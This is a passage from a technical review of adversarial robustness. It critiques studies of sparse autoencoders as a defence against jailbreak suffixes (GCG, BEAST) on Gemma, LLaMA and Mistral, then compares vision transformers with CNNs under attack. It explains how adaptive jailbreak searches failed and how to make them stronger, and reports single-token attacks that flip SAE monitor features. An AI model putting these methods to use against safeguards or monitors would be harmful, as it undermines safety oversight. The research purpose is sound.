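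Suppose two networks each have ten features, all at right angles, so neither has any superposition. Every feature is present on every input at a fixed size and with a random sign. In the first network, the features have equal variance, so an SAE that keeps two of them loses 80% of the total. In the second, two features account for 70% of the variance, so an SAE that keeps those two loses only 30%. Rescaling both networks to the same total variance, as standardising the activations might do, would not remove the difference.

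A network can also become easier to reconstruct by representing less information, and the robust GPT-2 model seems to have lost some. It matches the standard model at working out which of two named people a sentence refers to, with accuracy above 99%, but its score on completing a date range with a later year fell from 0.671 to 0.442. The lost information could account for some of the improvement in SAE loss. Dropping features reduces superposition in the toy model, but a real network can lose information without reducing overlap, or reduce overlap without losing information.

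The SAE is another source of error. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features the network uses. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tests a different SAE-based measure of superposition on 100 toy models whose true overlaps are known. The measure becomes less accurate when the sparsity penalty is very strong, when the SAE has too few code units to hold the features, and when it has so many that single features split into several. Plain reconstruction loss needs similar calibration before a 2.65% difference can be converted into an amount of superposition. Elimadi also cites that paper for evidence that adversarial training can expand a network's set of features, so the direction of the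 effect may differ between networks.

Measuring superposition involves no attack, so even a perfect measure of it would not measure robustness. SAE loss has correlated with robustness among models that differ in how much adversarial training they received, but that is no reason to expect it to rank two defences of different kinds. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes from its own experiments that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but does not claim that it is necessary. The single linear unit that Goodfellow and colleagues analysed suggests that superposition isn't necessary, since small changes to the unit's many inputs add up even though it has nothing in superposition.

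## Sparse autoencoders inserted into language models

The SAEs trained on ResNet18 and GPT-2 Small only read the networks' activations and did not change their outputs. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) instead replaced the activations at one layer of a language model with the SAE's reconstruction, which every later layer then used, and measured how often jailbreaks succeeded. The success rate fell by more than half, and they concluded that SAEs can serve as a lightweight defence. However, much of this drop also appears when nobody attacks the model.

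### Six models and three forms of each request

A language model keeps a vector of activations for each token, and each layer adds to it. Saiyed and colleagues took this vector, h, after one intermediate layer, encoded it into a sparse code with a pretrained sparse autoencoder (SAE), and passed the decoded reconstruction, ĥ, to the next layer. They did not change the language models' weights. The six models were Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, LLaMA 3 with 8 and 70 billion, and Mistral 7B.

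The requests came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that a safety-trained model should refuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway, in this case by adding an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens, to the end of the request. Saiyed and colleagues gave both versions of each model each request in three forms: on its own, with a suffix optimised against the undefended model, and with a suffix optimised against the model containing the SAE. Each condition had about 218 requests. The ASR here is the share of requests whose answers the judge classified as harmful.

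An attack on a model with an SAE is adaptive if the suffix was optimised against that same model, and a transfer attack if it was optimised against the model without the SAE. The experiment optimised suffixes with GCG, which follows gradients, here passed back through the SAE, and with BEAST, which uses the model's output scores instead of gradients.

Under adaptive GCG, the median ASR over the six models was 55.0% without an SAE and 19.05% with one. Under BEAST it was 19.35% and 9.7%. (The paper's full results give GCG medians of 53.2% and 20.0%, and one caption describes the headline figures as transfer results. But transferred suffixes have a median of about 14% on the models with an SAE, so the headline almost certainly refers to the adaptive attack.)

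### Sparsity, depth and the bottleneck argument

Saiyed and colleagues next varied L0, the number of active code units, with the SAE in layer 20 of Gemma 9B. Suffixes transferred from the undefended model succeeded on 21.2% of requests at an L0 of 310, 15.6% at 138, 14.4% at 68, 3.2% at 36 and 0.9% at 11. (This doesn't conflict with the toy models, where vulnerability rose with sparsity, because there it was the data that became sparser.)

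The trend is clear on Gemma, but a similar test on LLaMA 8B adds little evidence. Attack success there was 2.3% with 256 or 128 active units and 0.5% with 64 or 32, a difference between about five successful requests and one. On Gemma, inserting an SAE has a larger effect than making it sparser. The same suffixes succeed 77.3% of the time on the undefended model. Inserting even the least sparse SAE lowers that rate by 56 percentage points, and reducing L0 from 310 to 11 lowers it by another 20.

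The success rate also depends on the layer where the SAE is inserted. On Gemma 9B, transferred suffixes succeeded on 0.9% of requests with the SAE at layer 5, 13.9% at layer 20 and 51.4% at layer 35. On a seventh model, Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 0.0% at layer 7 but 59.6% at layer 23, no better than the undefended model's 58.8%. On LLaMA 8B, it did not exceed 7.3% at any of the seven layers tested. Saiyed and colleagues conclude that early layers protect best but may disturb ordinary behaviour, that late layers protect little, and that intermediate layers are the best compromise.

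Some of the results without a suffix weaken this reading. With the SAE at layer 5 of Gemma 9B, harmful requests succeeded 12.2% of the time on their own and 0.9% with the transferred suffix. At layer 27 of LLaMA 8B, the rates were 23.9% and 6.0%. In both cases, adding the suffix made the attack less likely to succeed. The low transfer rates therefore show that those suffixes stopped working, but they don't show that the model resists harmful requests.

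The choice of SAE can matter more than sparsity or depth. The main experiment and the layer test both put an SAE at layer 19 of LLaMA 8B, but the SAEs came from different releases. Transferred suffixes succeeded on 22.5% of requests with one SAE and 0.5% with the other.

Saiyed and colleagues propose that a representational bottleneck explains their results. A sparse code can express only some of the activation patterns the layer could otherwise produce, so an attacker has fewer patterns to exploit. They offer two kinds of evidence for this explanation.

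Adversarial suffixes activate different SAE features from random text, but they are hardly more alike than random texts are. The features most active on different suffixes had an average overlap of 0.36 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features two sets share by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined. Random texts overlapped with one another by 0.33 and with suffixes by only 0.09. The overlap among suffixes is therefore weak evidence that they rely on a shared set of features.

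The other evidence comes from the gradients. With the SAE in LLaMA 8B, the cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps rose from 0.50 to 0.80, and the final loss of the attack rose from 0.82 to 1.08. The gradients also lay in slightly fewer directions, with their effective rank falling from 1.88 to 1.72. On Gemma 9B, the similarity and the loss rose similarly, but the effective rank barely changed (1.85 and 1.84). The drop in effective rank, which most directly suggests a narrower space, appears in only one of the two models.

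### How often plain requests succeed

The table shows GCG results for all six models. "Own suffix" means the suffix was optimised against the version of the model in that column, so the last column shows the adaptive attack on the defended model.

| Model | Undefended, no suffix | Undefended, own suffix | With SAE, no suffix | With SAE, transferred suffix | With SAE, own suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
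| Gemma 2B | 13.8% | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 9B | 29.6% | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 52.8% | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| LLaMA 8B | 18.8% | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| LLaMA 70B | 21.6% | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6% | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |
| Mean | 30.9% | 58.5% | 16.0% | 17.5% | 23.2% |

The problem is clearest in Gemma 9B. Inserting the SAE lowers the success rate of plain harmful requests from 29.6% to 1.8%, or from about 65 requests to 4. These requests have no optimised suffix, so the drop can't come from making optimisation harder. Under the adaptive attack, the SAE lowers the ASR by 39 percentage points, and 28 of those points already appear without a suffix.

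On average, the SAE lowers the adaptive ASR by 35 points and the success rate of plain requests by 15, so about 42% of the reduction in adaptive ASR is present without any attack. The suffix raises the success rate above the no-attack baseline by 27.7 points on the undefended models and by 7.2 on those with an SAE.

Subtracting the baseline can mislead in its own way, because a model that already complies with half of all requests leaves the suffix fewer refusals to overturn. An alternative is to divide the added success by the share of requests that failed without a suffix. On Gemma 2B, 9B and 27B, the suffix then overturns a net 46%, 68% and 47% of failures without the SAE, and 17%, 37% and 12% with it. This supports some real protection against GCG. (The figures are net because a suffix can also spoil a request that would have succeeded alone. Comparing results request by request would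 separate the two.)

LLaMA 8B showed the opposite effect. Plain requests succeeded more often with the SAE inserted (26.1%) than without it (18.8%). The difference is a little under two standard errors and may be due to chance. If it's real, this SAE damaged the model's refusals more than its ability to answer.

### Where the adaptive search failed

On LLaMA 8B with the SAE, the adaptive suffix succeeded on 14.2% of requests, the transferred one on 22.5%, and the request alone on 26.1%. On LLaMA 70B the figures were 5.5%, 18.1% and 10.1%.

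As with the image defences, an adaptive attack that does worse than a transferred attack or no attack suggests that the search failed, so 14.2% and 5.5% are poor estimates of what an attacker could achieve. The adaptive search could have returned the transferred suffixes, which are also 20 tokens long, and an attacker can omit the suffix without searching. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gaps. The adaptive suffix's success rate is about three standard errors below the plain request's on LLaMA 8B, and about three and a half below the transferred suffix's on LLaMA 70B.

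The search also optimises a loss, which need not track what the judge later labels harmful. Results on LLaMA 70B suggest that this matters. Saiyed and colleagues took suffixes optimised through the model's SAE and tried them on the undefended model, where they succeeded on 42.7% of requests, almost the same rate as suffixes built for that model. The gradients must have carried useful information, yet the suffixes did badly on the model with the SAE, which had supplied those gradients. Perhaps that model begins to comply and then writes something too garbled to count as harmful.

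Mistral 7B falls between the two patterns. With the SAE, 16.1% of requests succeeded both with and without the adaptive suffix. But the GCG suffix added only 4.6 percentage points on the undefended model, so GCG was a weak test of Mistral even without the SAE.

The largest improvements in the headline comparison come from the three models where the adaptive attack did no better than using no attack. The SAE appears to cut ASR by a factor of 3.3 on Mistral, 3.5 on LLaMA 8B and 7.8 on LLaMA 70B. On the three Gemma models, where the adaptive suffix beat both alternatives, the factor is between 1.8 and 2.2.

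An attacker would use whichever option works best. Taking the highest of the three rates for each defended model gives 23.9%, 38.1%, 41.5%, 26.1%, 18.1% and 16.1%, with a median of 25.0%. The median for the undefended models stays at 53.2%. The SAE still halves the median rate, though both medians are lower bounds.

Masked gradients could still explain the protection, although Saiyed and colleagues argue that they can't because the attacker has full access to gradients throughout. Attackers also had correct gradients for k-winners-take-all, and its robustness disappeared once an attack averaged over the jumps in its output. The SAEs in the LLaMA sparsity test use much the same operation on their code units. Those in the Gemma models use JumpReLU, where a unit switches on abruptly at a threshold. The gradient contains no information about either kind of jump. The jumps may be too small to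 matter here, but Saiyed and colleagues did not try an attack designed to handle them.

They also describe the more similar gradients and slower progress as "optimization stagnation". Either masked gradients or a shortage of good suffixes could cause this, and the higher final loss fits both explanations. The LLaMA results favour the first explanation, a stalled search, at least for those two models.

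A longer search would help decide between these explanations. Saiyed and colleagues compared 500 steps of GCG with 1,500 on the same 50 requests.

| Suffix optimised against | Tried on | Gemma 9B, 500 → 1,500 steps | LLaMA 8B, 500 → 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | Model with SAE | 10% → 4% | 34% → 34% |
| Model with SAE | Undefended model | 32% → 38% | 24% → 64% |
| Model with SAE | Model with SAE | not reported | not reported |

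They take the first row as a sign that longer optimisation doesn't easily overcome the bottleneck. But these suffixes come from a search run without the SAE, so running it longer only fits them more closely to the undefended model. Testing the claim would require a longer search through the SAE, with the resulting suffixes tried on the defended model, and that condition is missing. The second row gives some reason to expect a higher success rate there. On LLaMA 8B, another 1,000 steps of search through the SAE raised success on the undefended model from 12 requests to 32, so the search was far from finished at 500 steps, the number used for the headline results.

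### An attack weaker than no attack

BEAST provides weaker independent support than it seems to, because its suffixes generally don't raise the success rate. It doesn't depend on gradients, and the SAE still halves its success. But averaged over the six undefended models, BEAST succeeds on 20.4% of requests, while the same requests without a suffix succeed on 30.9%. It does worse than the plain request on four models, ties on Gemma 2B and gains less than a percentage point on LLaMA 70B. On Gemma 27B, adding the suffix lowers success from 52.8% to 31.2%.

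BEAST, at least as configured here, succeeded less often than plain requests, so an attacker who wanted harmful answers from these models would not use it. Its two sets of suffixes were already weak, and their average success rate fell from 19.35% to 9.7% with an SAE in place. The rate for plain requests fell by about the same proportion, from 30.9% to 16.0%. In one exception to the average fall, adaptive BEAST succeeded more often on LLaMA 8B with the SAE (17.0%) than without it (12.4%).

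### Three judges, three verdicts

Saiyed and colleagues also tested the models on 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts that weren't optimised against any of them, and scored the answers with three automatic judges.

| Judge | Mean ASR, undefended | Mean ASR, with SAE |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 23.2% | 16.0% |
| WildGuard classifier | 44.8% | 41.4% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 96.0% | 96.9% |

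The SAE reduces successful jailbreaks by almost a third when the HarmBench classifier scores the responses, but it makes little difference when WildGuard scores them and none when the phrase search does. The 95% confidence intervals for attack success rate with and without the SAE overlap for all three judges. Under HarmBench, they are 16.5% to 30.0% without the SAE and 9.2% to 22.7% with it.

The phrase search looks for stock refusals such as "I can't help" and counts everything else as a success. The test is crude, but it distinguishes a model that refuses from one that fails to produce anything harmful. If the SAE had made the models refuse more often, the success rate from the phrase search should have fallen. We would expect a drop in harmful answers with no rise in refusals if the SAE made some answers useless, though the model could also be giving more harmless answers that contain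 no stock phrase.

A judge's instructions can count a damaged model's output as safe. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) alters SAE features related to harmful content in several languages, and its judging instructions count an answer as safe if it is "incoherent, repetitive, nonsensical". This rule is sensible for measuring harm, but a model that produced only noise would get a perfect score under it. The study's separate fluency score would reveal that failure.

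### Reconstruction error as damage

The original activation is h = ĥ + e, where ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction and e is the reconstruction error. Inserting the SAE subtracts e from the activation at that layer on every input, adversarial or not. If later layers depend on information in e to produce a working answer, the model gets worse at both harmful and harmless tasks, and ASR falls as a result.

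*When Safety Speaks a Language* trained SAEs for LLaMA 8B and Qwen 7B using a published recipe for SAEs like those in Saiyed and colleagues' layer tests. Averaged over all layers, the SAEs explained 76% to 87% of the variance in the activations. The unexplained variance corresponds to a substantial reconstruction error, 35% to 49% as large as the activations' typical distance from their mean.

Most of that error seems to matter little for predicting ordinary text, since the same SAEs recovered 97.5% to 99.1% of the language-modelling loss. This is the best evidence that inserting an SAE leaves the model largely intact. But "loss recovered" is a generous scale:

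loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the SAE, and L₀ is its loss when every activation at that layer is zero. Zeroing a layer can greatly increase the loss, which makes the denominator large. Suppose it raises the loss from 2 nats to 12. An SAE that recovers 98% then leaves a loss of 2.2 nats, which raises the model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 22%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that an SAE with 16 million code units, inserted into GPT-4, scored 98.2%, yet the resulting loss was what a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute would reach.

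Other measurements also show that inserting an SAE makes a language model substantially worse at predicting text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) replaced one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small model, which raised perplexity from 25 to 40. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) inserted an SAE from Gemma Scope, the collection that also supplied Saiyed and colleagues' Gemma SAEs. The SAE added 0.863 nats to the loss of the base version of Gemma 2B and 0.886 to that of the chat version, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.4. This SAE may have differed in layer or sparsity from the one in the jailbreak experiment, so these figures can't be applied directly to that experiment.

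Loss can also miss damage that appears when a model has to write an answer. In *Line of Sight* (2025), an SAE inserted into a model that handles text and images recovered about as much loss as SAEs in language models usually do. Accuracy on questions about images fell slightly when the SAE was applied only to the image tokens. When it was applied to all tokens, accuracy fell almost to chance and the model stopped giving coherent answers.

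Saiyed and colleagues report no test of general ability. When they write that an intermediate layer preserves clean behaviour, they mean that harmful requests without a suffix rarely succeed. That rate would be low whether the model refuses the requests or can no longer answer them. Damage to the model would also explain why the ASR falls as L0 falls, because a sparser code generally has a larger reconstruction error. The layer results fit this explanation less well, because although an error introduced early passes through more of the network, the size of the error also differs between layers.

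An intervention can make a model both safer and much less capable. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, amplified a single SAE feature associated with refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small language model. At the stronger of their two main settings, refusals of unsafe prompts in the WildGuard test set rose from 58% to 96%, and the average ASR of a multi-turn jailbreak fell from 56% to 33%. The same setting lowered accuracy from 69% to 36% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with a chance score of 25%, and from 83% to 36% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It also raised refusals of safe prompts from 6% to 68%. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so over-refusal doesn't explain the lost accuracy. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back after steering, so the damage came from amplifying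 the feature rather than from imperfect reconstruction.

### Controls that would separate robustness from damage

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, tested an SAE defence with most of the controls that the bottleneck experiment lacks. They find the code units that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request, shift those units back and restore the reconstruction error:

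h′ = D(z + αs) + e, with e = h − D(z)

where z is the code, D the decoder, s the shift and α its strength. Because D is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, this simplifies to h′ = h + αW_d s, where W_d is the decoder's matrix. With α at zero the model is exactly the original, so reconstruction error can't contribute to the safety gain.

Assogba and colleagues measured MMLU, instruction following and the fluency of responses to harmful prompts. For each limit on how much any of these could fall, they picked the setting with the highest safety score. On all four models, their method gave a better trade-off between safety and utility than shifting the activations directly, including against a jailbreak that adapts its prompts to the target's replies. One simplified version of the method, on LLaMA 8B, had high safety but low utility, so it would have looked like a success if they had measured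 only safety. The results for the full method suggest that SAE features can help defend a model, but they are little evidence about bottlenecks, because the method passes everything through unchanged apart from the chosen shift.

Three of their four models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 9B and LLaMA 8B) also appear in the main bottleneck experiment, so the same tests could be run in that experiment. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) also measures general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following on the two Gemma models under steering. Running such benchmarks at every L0 and layer would show whether ASR falls before general ability does. Adding harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones would show whether the model still answers when it should.

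A more direct experiment would restore the error gradually by passing on ĥ + te and raising t from 0 to 1. The model uses only the SAE's reconstruction at t = 0 and is undefended at t = 1. If ASR and general ability rise together as t increases, damage is the simpler explanation for the low ASR. If a moderate t restores ability while ASR stays low, the case for robustness is much stronger.

Another useful control would replace the SAE's reconstruction error, e, with random noise, scaled either to the size of e or to add the same language-modelling loss. A suffix optimised closely for one set of activations might stop working after almost any disturbance, whether or not sparsity is involved. An SAE with random directions, trained only until it matches the reconstruction error, would test whether the learned features contribute anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives a reason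 to doubt that they do. On synthetic data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

Each of these comparisons would need a working adaptive attack. At a minimum, its search on the defended model should start from the transferred suffix, run for 1,500 steps or more, and keep the plain request as an option.

### Attacks on the autoencoder's own features

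A year earlier, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) had found SAEs fragile in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They adapted the same optimiser, GCG, to Gemma 2B, Gemma 9B and LLaMA 8B. Their SAE monitored the model from outside, and they counted an attack as successful if it changed the SAE's code, regardless of the model's answer.

Each attack could replace one token or add one at the end. The researchers selected 200 pairs of unrelated texts for each combination of model, SAE and dataset, and ran separate attacks on every token position. For the whole SAE code, they measured the share of the most active features that two texts had in common. For single features, they reported the attack success rate (ASR), counting an attack as successful if it switched a chosen feature on or off.

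In one example, replacing "sales" with "defenses" in the headline "Federated sales decline in August" raised its overlap with a sports headline from 27% to 61%. In general, a one-token change could nearly double the overlap with an unrelated text, or leave only 20% to 30% of the original features among the most active. Attacks could switch more than 60% of the selected features, and about 90% when the goal was to turn a feature off. These results are averages over all token positions, so they understate the risk from a real attacker, who would pick the best position.

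The attack consistently failed at one task, which was to activate the features that were least active on the original text. Li and colleagues suggest that many of these features are dead, meaning that no input activates them. A dead feature would count as perfectly robust, as would a classifier that always gives the same output, because no attack can change either one. An SAE with many dead features could therefore have a low ASR on this task without being a more reliable monitor.

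Li and colleagues also had another language model replace one word with a synonym, 50 times per text, and measured the same quantities, which provides a no-attack baseline. The synonyms left 66% to 73% of the most active features in place and never switched any of the selected single features. The baseline for the single-feature ASR is therefore zero, and the reported rates reflect the attack. The adversarial token's effect on the code as a whole should be judged against an overlap of about 70%, not 100%, because even harmless edits change the code.

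They also checked whether the attack had changed the language model's own activations. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe to detect one broad property, such as whether a headline is about business. After the attack, the probe missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often, and usually less than 2. The activations therefore seem to have kept their broad meaning while the SAE's description of them changed. But each probe tested only one property, so finer details may have changed along with the SAE's description.

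The two papers' success rates count different events, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether SAEs are robust. A large change in an SAE's code is neither necessary nor sufficient for the model to give a harmful answer. Fragile codes might contribute to the low jailbreak rates. If one unusual token replaces most of the active features, a suffix of 20 such tokens could push the activations to where the SAE reconstructs them badly, and the answer might become incoherent. Measuring the reconstruction error separately for plain requests, transferred suffixes and adaptive suffixes would test this.

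## Vision transformers and convolutional networks under the same attack

Image classifiers need no judge to tell whether an attack worked, because a label is either right or wrong. Comparing two kinds of classifier is still difficult, as a long dispute over network design shows. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across an image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and uses an operation called attention to combine information from all of them. Around 2021, several groups reported that ViTs resist adversarial examples better than CNNs.

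In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) tested vision transformers and convolutional networks (CNNs) with PGD and AutoAttack. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, the transformer ViT-S/16 kept 55.4% accuracy under PGD, while no CNN kept more than 30.0%. Adding convolutional layers from a ResNet, a standard CNN, to a larger transformer lowered its accuracy from 48.9% to 45.5% under PGD and from 39.8% to 27.7% under AutoAttack.

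However, the budget was only 0.001 on pixel values from 0 to 1. That is about a quarter of one 8-bit step, so saving the attacked image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round the whole perturbation away.

### Matching size and training

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier comparisons were unfair. These typically compared ResNet-50, with 25 million parameters, to ViT-B, with 86 million, and the two models differed in training data, training length and data augmentation (random alterations to the training images). Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters. They trained both for 100 epochs on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 reached a clean accuracy of 76.9% and DeiT-S reached 76.8%.

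Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 0.001, the transformer DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and the convolutional ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At 4/255, a more common budget, both fell to 0%. Bai and colleagues then trained both models adversarially at 4/255. The last column of the table shows the ASR under AutoAttack on inputs that each model classified correctly before the attack.

| Model | Activation function | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | ASR |
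|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% | 60.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% | 47.3% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% | 46.6% |

Transformers normally use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Switching ResNet-50 to GELU removed a nine-point gap without adding attention. Bai and colleagues attribute the gap to the sharp corner in ReLU, which earlier work had found to weaken adversarial training.

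The training recipes were still not identical. ResNet-50 became unstable when adversarially trained with the transformer's optimiser or its strong augmentation. DeiT-S trained with the CNN's recipe reached only 31.9% accuracy under PGD, about eight points below the ResNet-50 with GELU, so a shared recipe would have favoured the CNN. The two networks tied when each had a recipe that suited it, which is arguably the fairer test, but the result depends on that choice.

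Training also explained a larger gap under a different attack. The Texture Patch Attack covers up to 10% of an image with small textured patches. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy against it and ResNet-50 only 19.7%, although the two models were matched on clean accuracy. But DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. ResNet-50 reached 49.1% with CutMix alone and 52.4% with CutMix and random distortions, while its clean accuracy hardly changed.

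The transformer kept its lead on images unlike the training data, such as stylised or corrupted photographs. DeiT-S led by 9 points on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, and Bai and colleagues attributed the transformer's lead to attention itself. Two of them later worked on *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022), which cast doubt on that explanation. Its CNNs matched transformers on images unlike the training data by cutting the input into patches, enlarging the filters, and using fewer activation and normalisation layers. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) also found no clear winner once they included recent CNNs.

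### Attacks on a single patch

In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for attacks that would hurt transformers more than CNNs. Their attack finds the patch that receives the most attention in the transformer's fifth layer and changes only that patch, which is 1/196 of the image. It can change the patch's pixels by any amount, and it searches for changes that raise the classification loss and draw still more attention to the patch. Against a CNN, the attack picks the patch where the loss has the largest gradients.

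Fu and colleagues also tested variants of the attack that limit how many pixels can change or how much each pixel's value can change. The table gives the accuracy of the publicly released versions of the two networks on 2,500 ImageNet images.

| What the attacker may change | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One patch, each value by up to 8/255 | 66.83% | 51.16% |
| One patch, each value by up to 128/255 | 14.50% | 24.64% |
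| One patch, by any amount | 6.25% | 24.00% |
| 0.4% of the pixels, all in one patch | 16.63% | 26.52% |
| 0.4% of the pixels, anywhere | 6.77% | 0.36% |

The last two rows have the same ℓ0 budget. The CNN is more robust when the altered pixels must all lie in one patch, but the transformer is more robust when they can lie anywhere. Fu and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends on how densely and how strongly an attack perturbs each patch.

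The reversal does not depend on an attack designed for transformers. Patch-Fool was built to defeat attention, but the unlimited one-patch figures for both networks come from a search on the ordinary classification loss, without the attention term. Choosing the patch at random still gives 7.41% for DeiT-S and 31.57% for ResNet-50.

Other figures show that the search was incomplete. When the attacker could change 0.05% of the pixels, ResNet-50 kept 38.54% accuracy if those pixels had to lie within 32 patches and 49.20% if they could lie anywhere. An attacker who can change pixels anywhere can also choose ones within 32 patches, so the true accuracy in the second case cannot be higher than in the first. The search therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 10.66% of the images. The same check on DeiT-S gives a gap of only 3.3 points, so the error differs between the two networks.

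*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) also found CNNs more robust than ViTs against patch attacks, even when the patch was placed at random without aligning it to the transformer's grid. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, was as robust as the CNNs. When Fu and colleagues perturbed the whole image, Swin was less robust than transformers with global attention but more robust than CNNs of similar size. How far attention reaches may therefore matter more than whether a network is a transformer.

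### Modern CNNs and state-space models

ResNet-50 dates from 2015 and is no longer a good representative of CNNs. ConvNeXt, a CNN from 2022, performs about as well as transformers on ordinary images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four adversarially trained ImageNet models on the same 1,000 images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

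| Model | Type | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | CNN | 44.5 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 40.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86.6 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 33.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 197.8 | 78.8% | 60.1% | 23.7% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 196.5 | 79.7% | 62.3% | 21.8% |

The two CNNs differ by 18 points in accuracy under attack, while the best CNN and the best transformer differ by 2.2 points, or 22 images, which could be due to chance. Model size and training account for part of the larger differences, since ResNet-101 is the smallest model and was trained on a shorter schedule with weaker augmentation.

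These models come from ARES-Bench, a benchmark of 55 ImageNet models that Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. They concluded that adversarial training works much better on transformers than on CNNs. The comparison between Swin and ResNet fits that conclusion, but most of the advantage disappears when Swin is compared with ConvNeXt-L, which is also a CNN.

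Robust fine-tuning can favour CNNs over vision transformers. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) ranks pretrained networks after five epochs of robust fine-tuning on new tasks. ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50 took the first four places, each appearing twice with different training losses. The attention-only networks DeiT-S and ViT-B came 22nd and 23rd, although they too started from adversarially trained weights.

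State-space models are a third family. They read the patches as a sequence and carry a running summary from one to the next, so their computation grows in proportion to the number of patches, while that of full attention grows with the square of that number. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) compared two of them, VMamba and MambaVision, with ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin. The state-space models did best at small perturbation budgets. The smaller ones also beat Swin against white-box attacks, but the larger ones did not. The state-space models kept over 90% robustness against smooth, low-frequency perturbations, even strong ones, but lost accuracy quickly under fine-grained ones.

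After adversarial fine-tuning, the state-space models had the best clean and robust accuracy on Imagenette (224 by 224 pixels), but ViTs did better on CIFAR-10 (32 by 32). Both datasets have ten classes, so the number of classes cannot explain the reversal.

Patch attacks also gave a mixed result in *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024). VMamba kept higher accuracy than Swin under attacks on one to four patches, but its accuracy usually fell faster as the number of attacked patches rose.

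None of this supports a general ranking of the three families. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the comparisons of transformers and CNNs as largely empirical, with no analysis of what attention does during adversarial training. The early claim holds for particular released models under tiny perturbations spread over the whole image, but tests with better-matched training, patch attacks and newer CNNs do not support it for transformers in general.

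### Why an equal ε is not an equal test

Comparisons across datasets are even harder, because the same ℓ∞ budget allows a larger ℓ2 change in a larger image. In an image represented by d numbers, an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows an ℓ2 change of up to ε√d. At ε = 8/255, this maximum is 1.74 for a 32 by 32 colour image (d = 3,072) and 12.2 for a 224 by 224 colour image (d = 150,528).

The sevenfold difference does not make the attack seven times as harmful. Suppose a classifier first shrinks the large image to 32 by 32 by averaging each block of 7 by 7 pixels. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most 8/255, each average can also change by at most 8/255. The ℓ∞ budget therefore allows exactly the same change to the small image as if the attacker had perturbed it directly, although the ℓ2 size of the perturbation is seven times as large. With equal ℓ2 budgets, this classifier would look much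 more robust on large images. Another network might use the fine detail that averaging discards, which gives the attacker more to exploit at the same ε, so no single conversion between image sizes is right for both networks.

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, used ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on ImageNet. Spread evenly across an image, the ImageNet budget is the smaller one, changing each pixel value by 0.66 8-bit steps compared with 2.3 on CIFAR-10. They measured higher robustness on ImageNet and noted that this was expected given the budgets.

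*RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the public ranking, fixes the attack and the threat model so that results are comparable within each task. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averages the ranked models by task. The last column below is one minus the ratio of the two averages.

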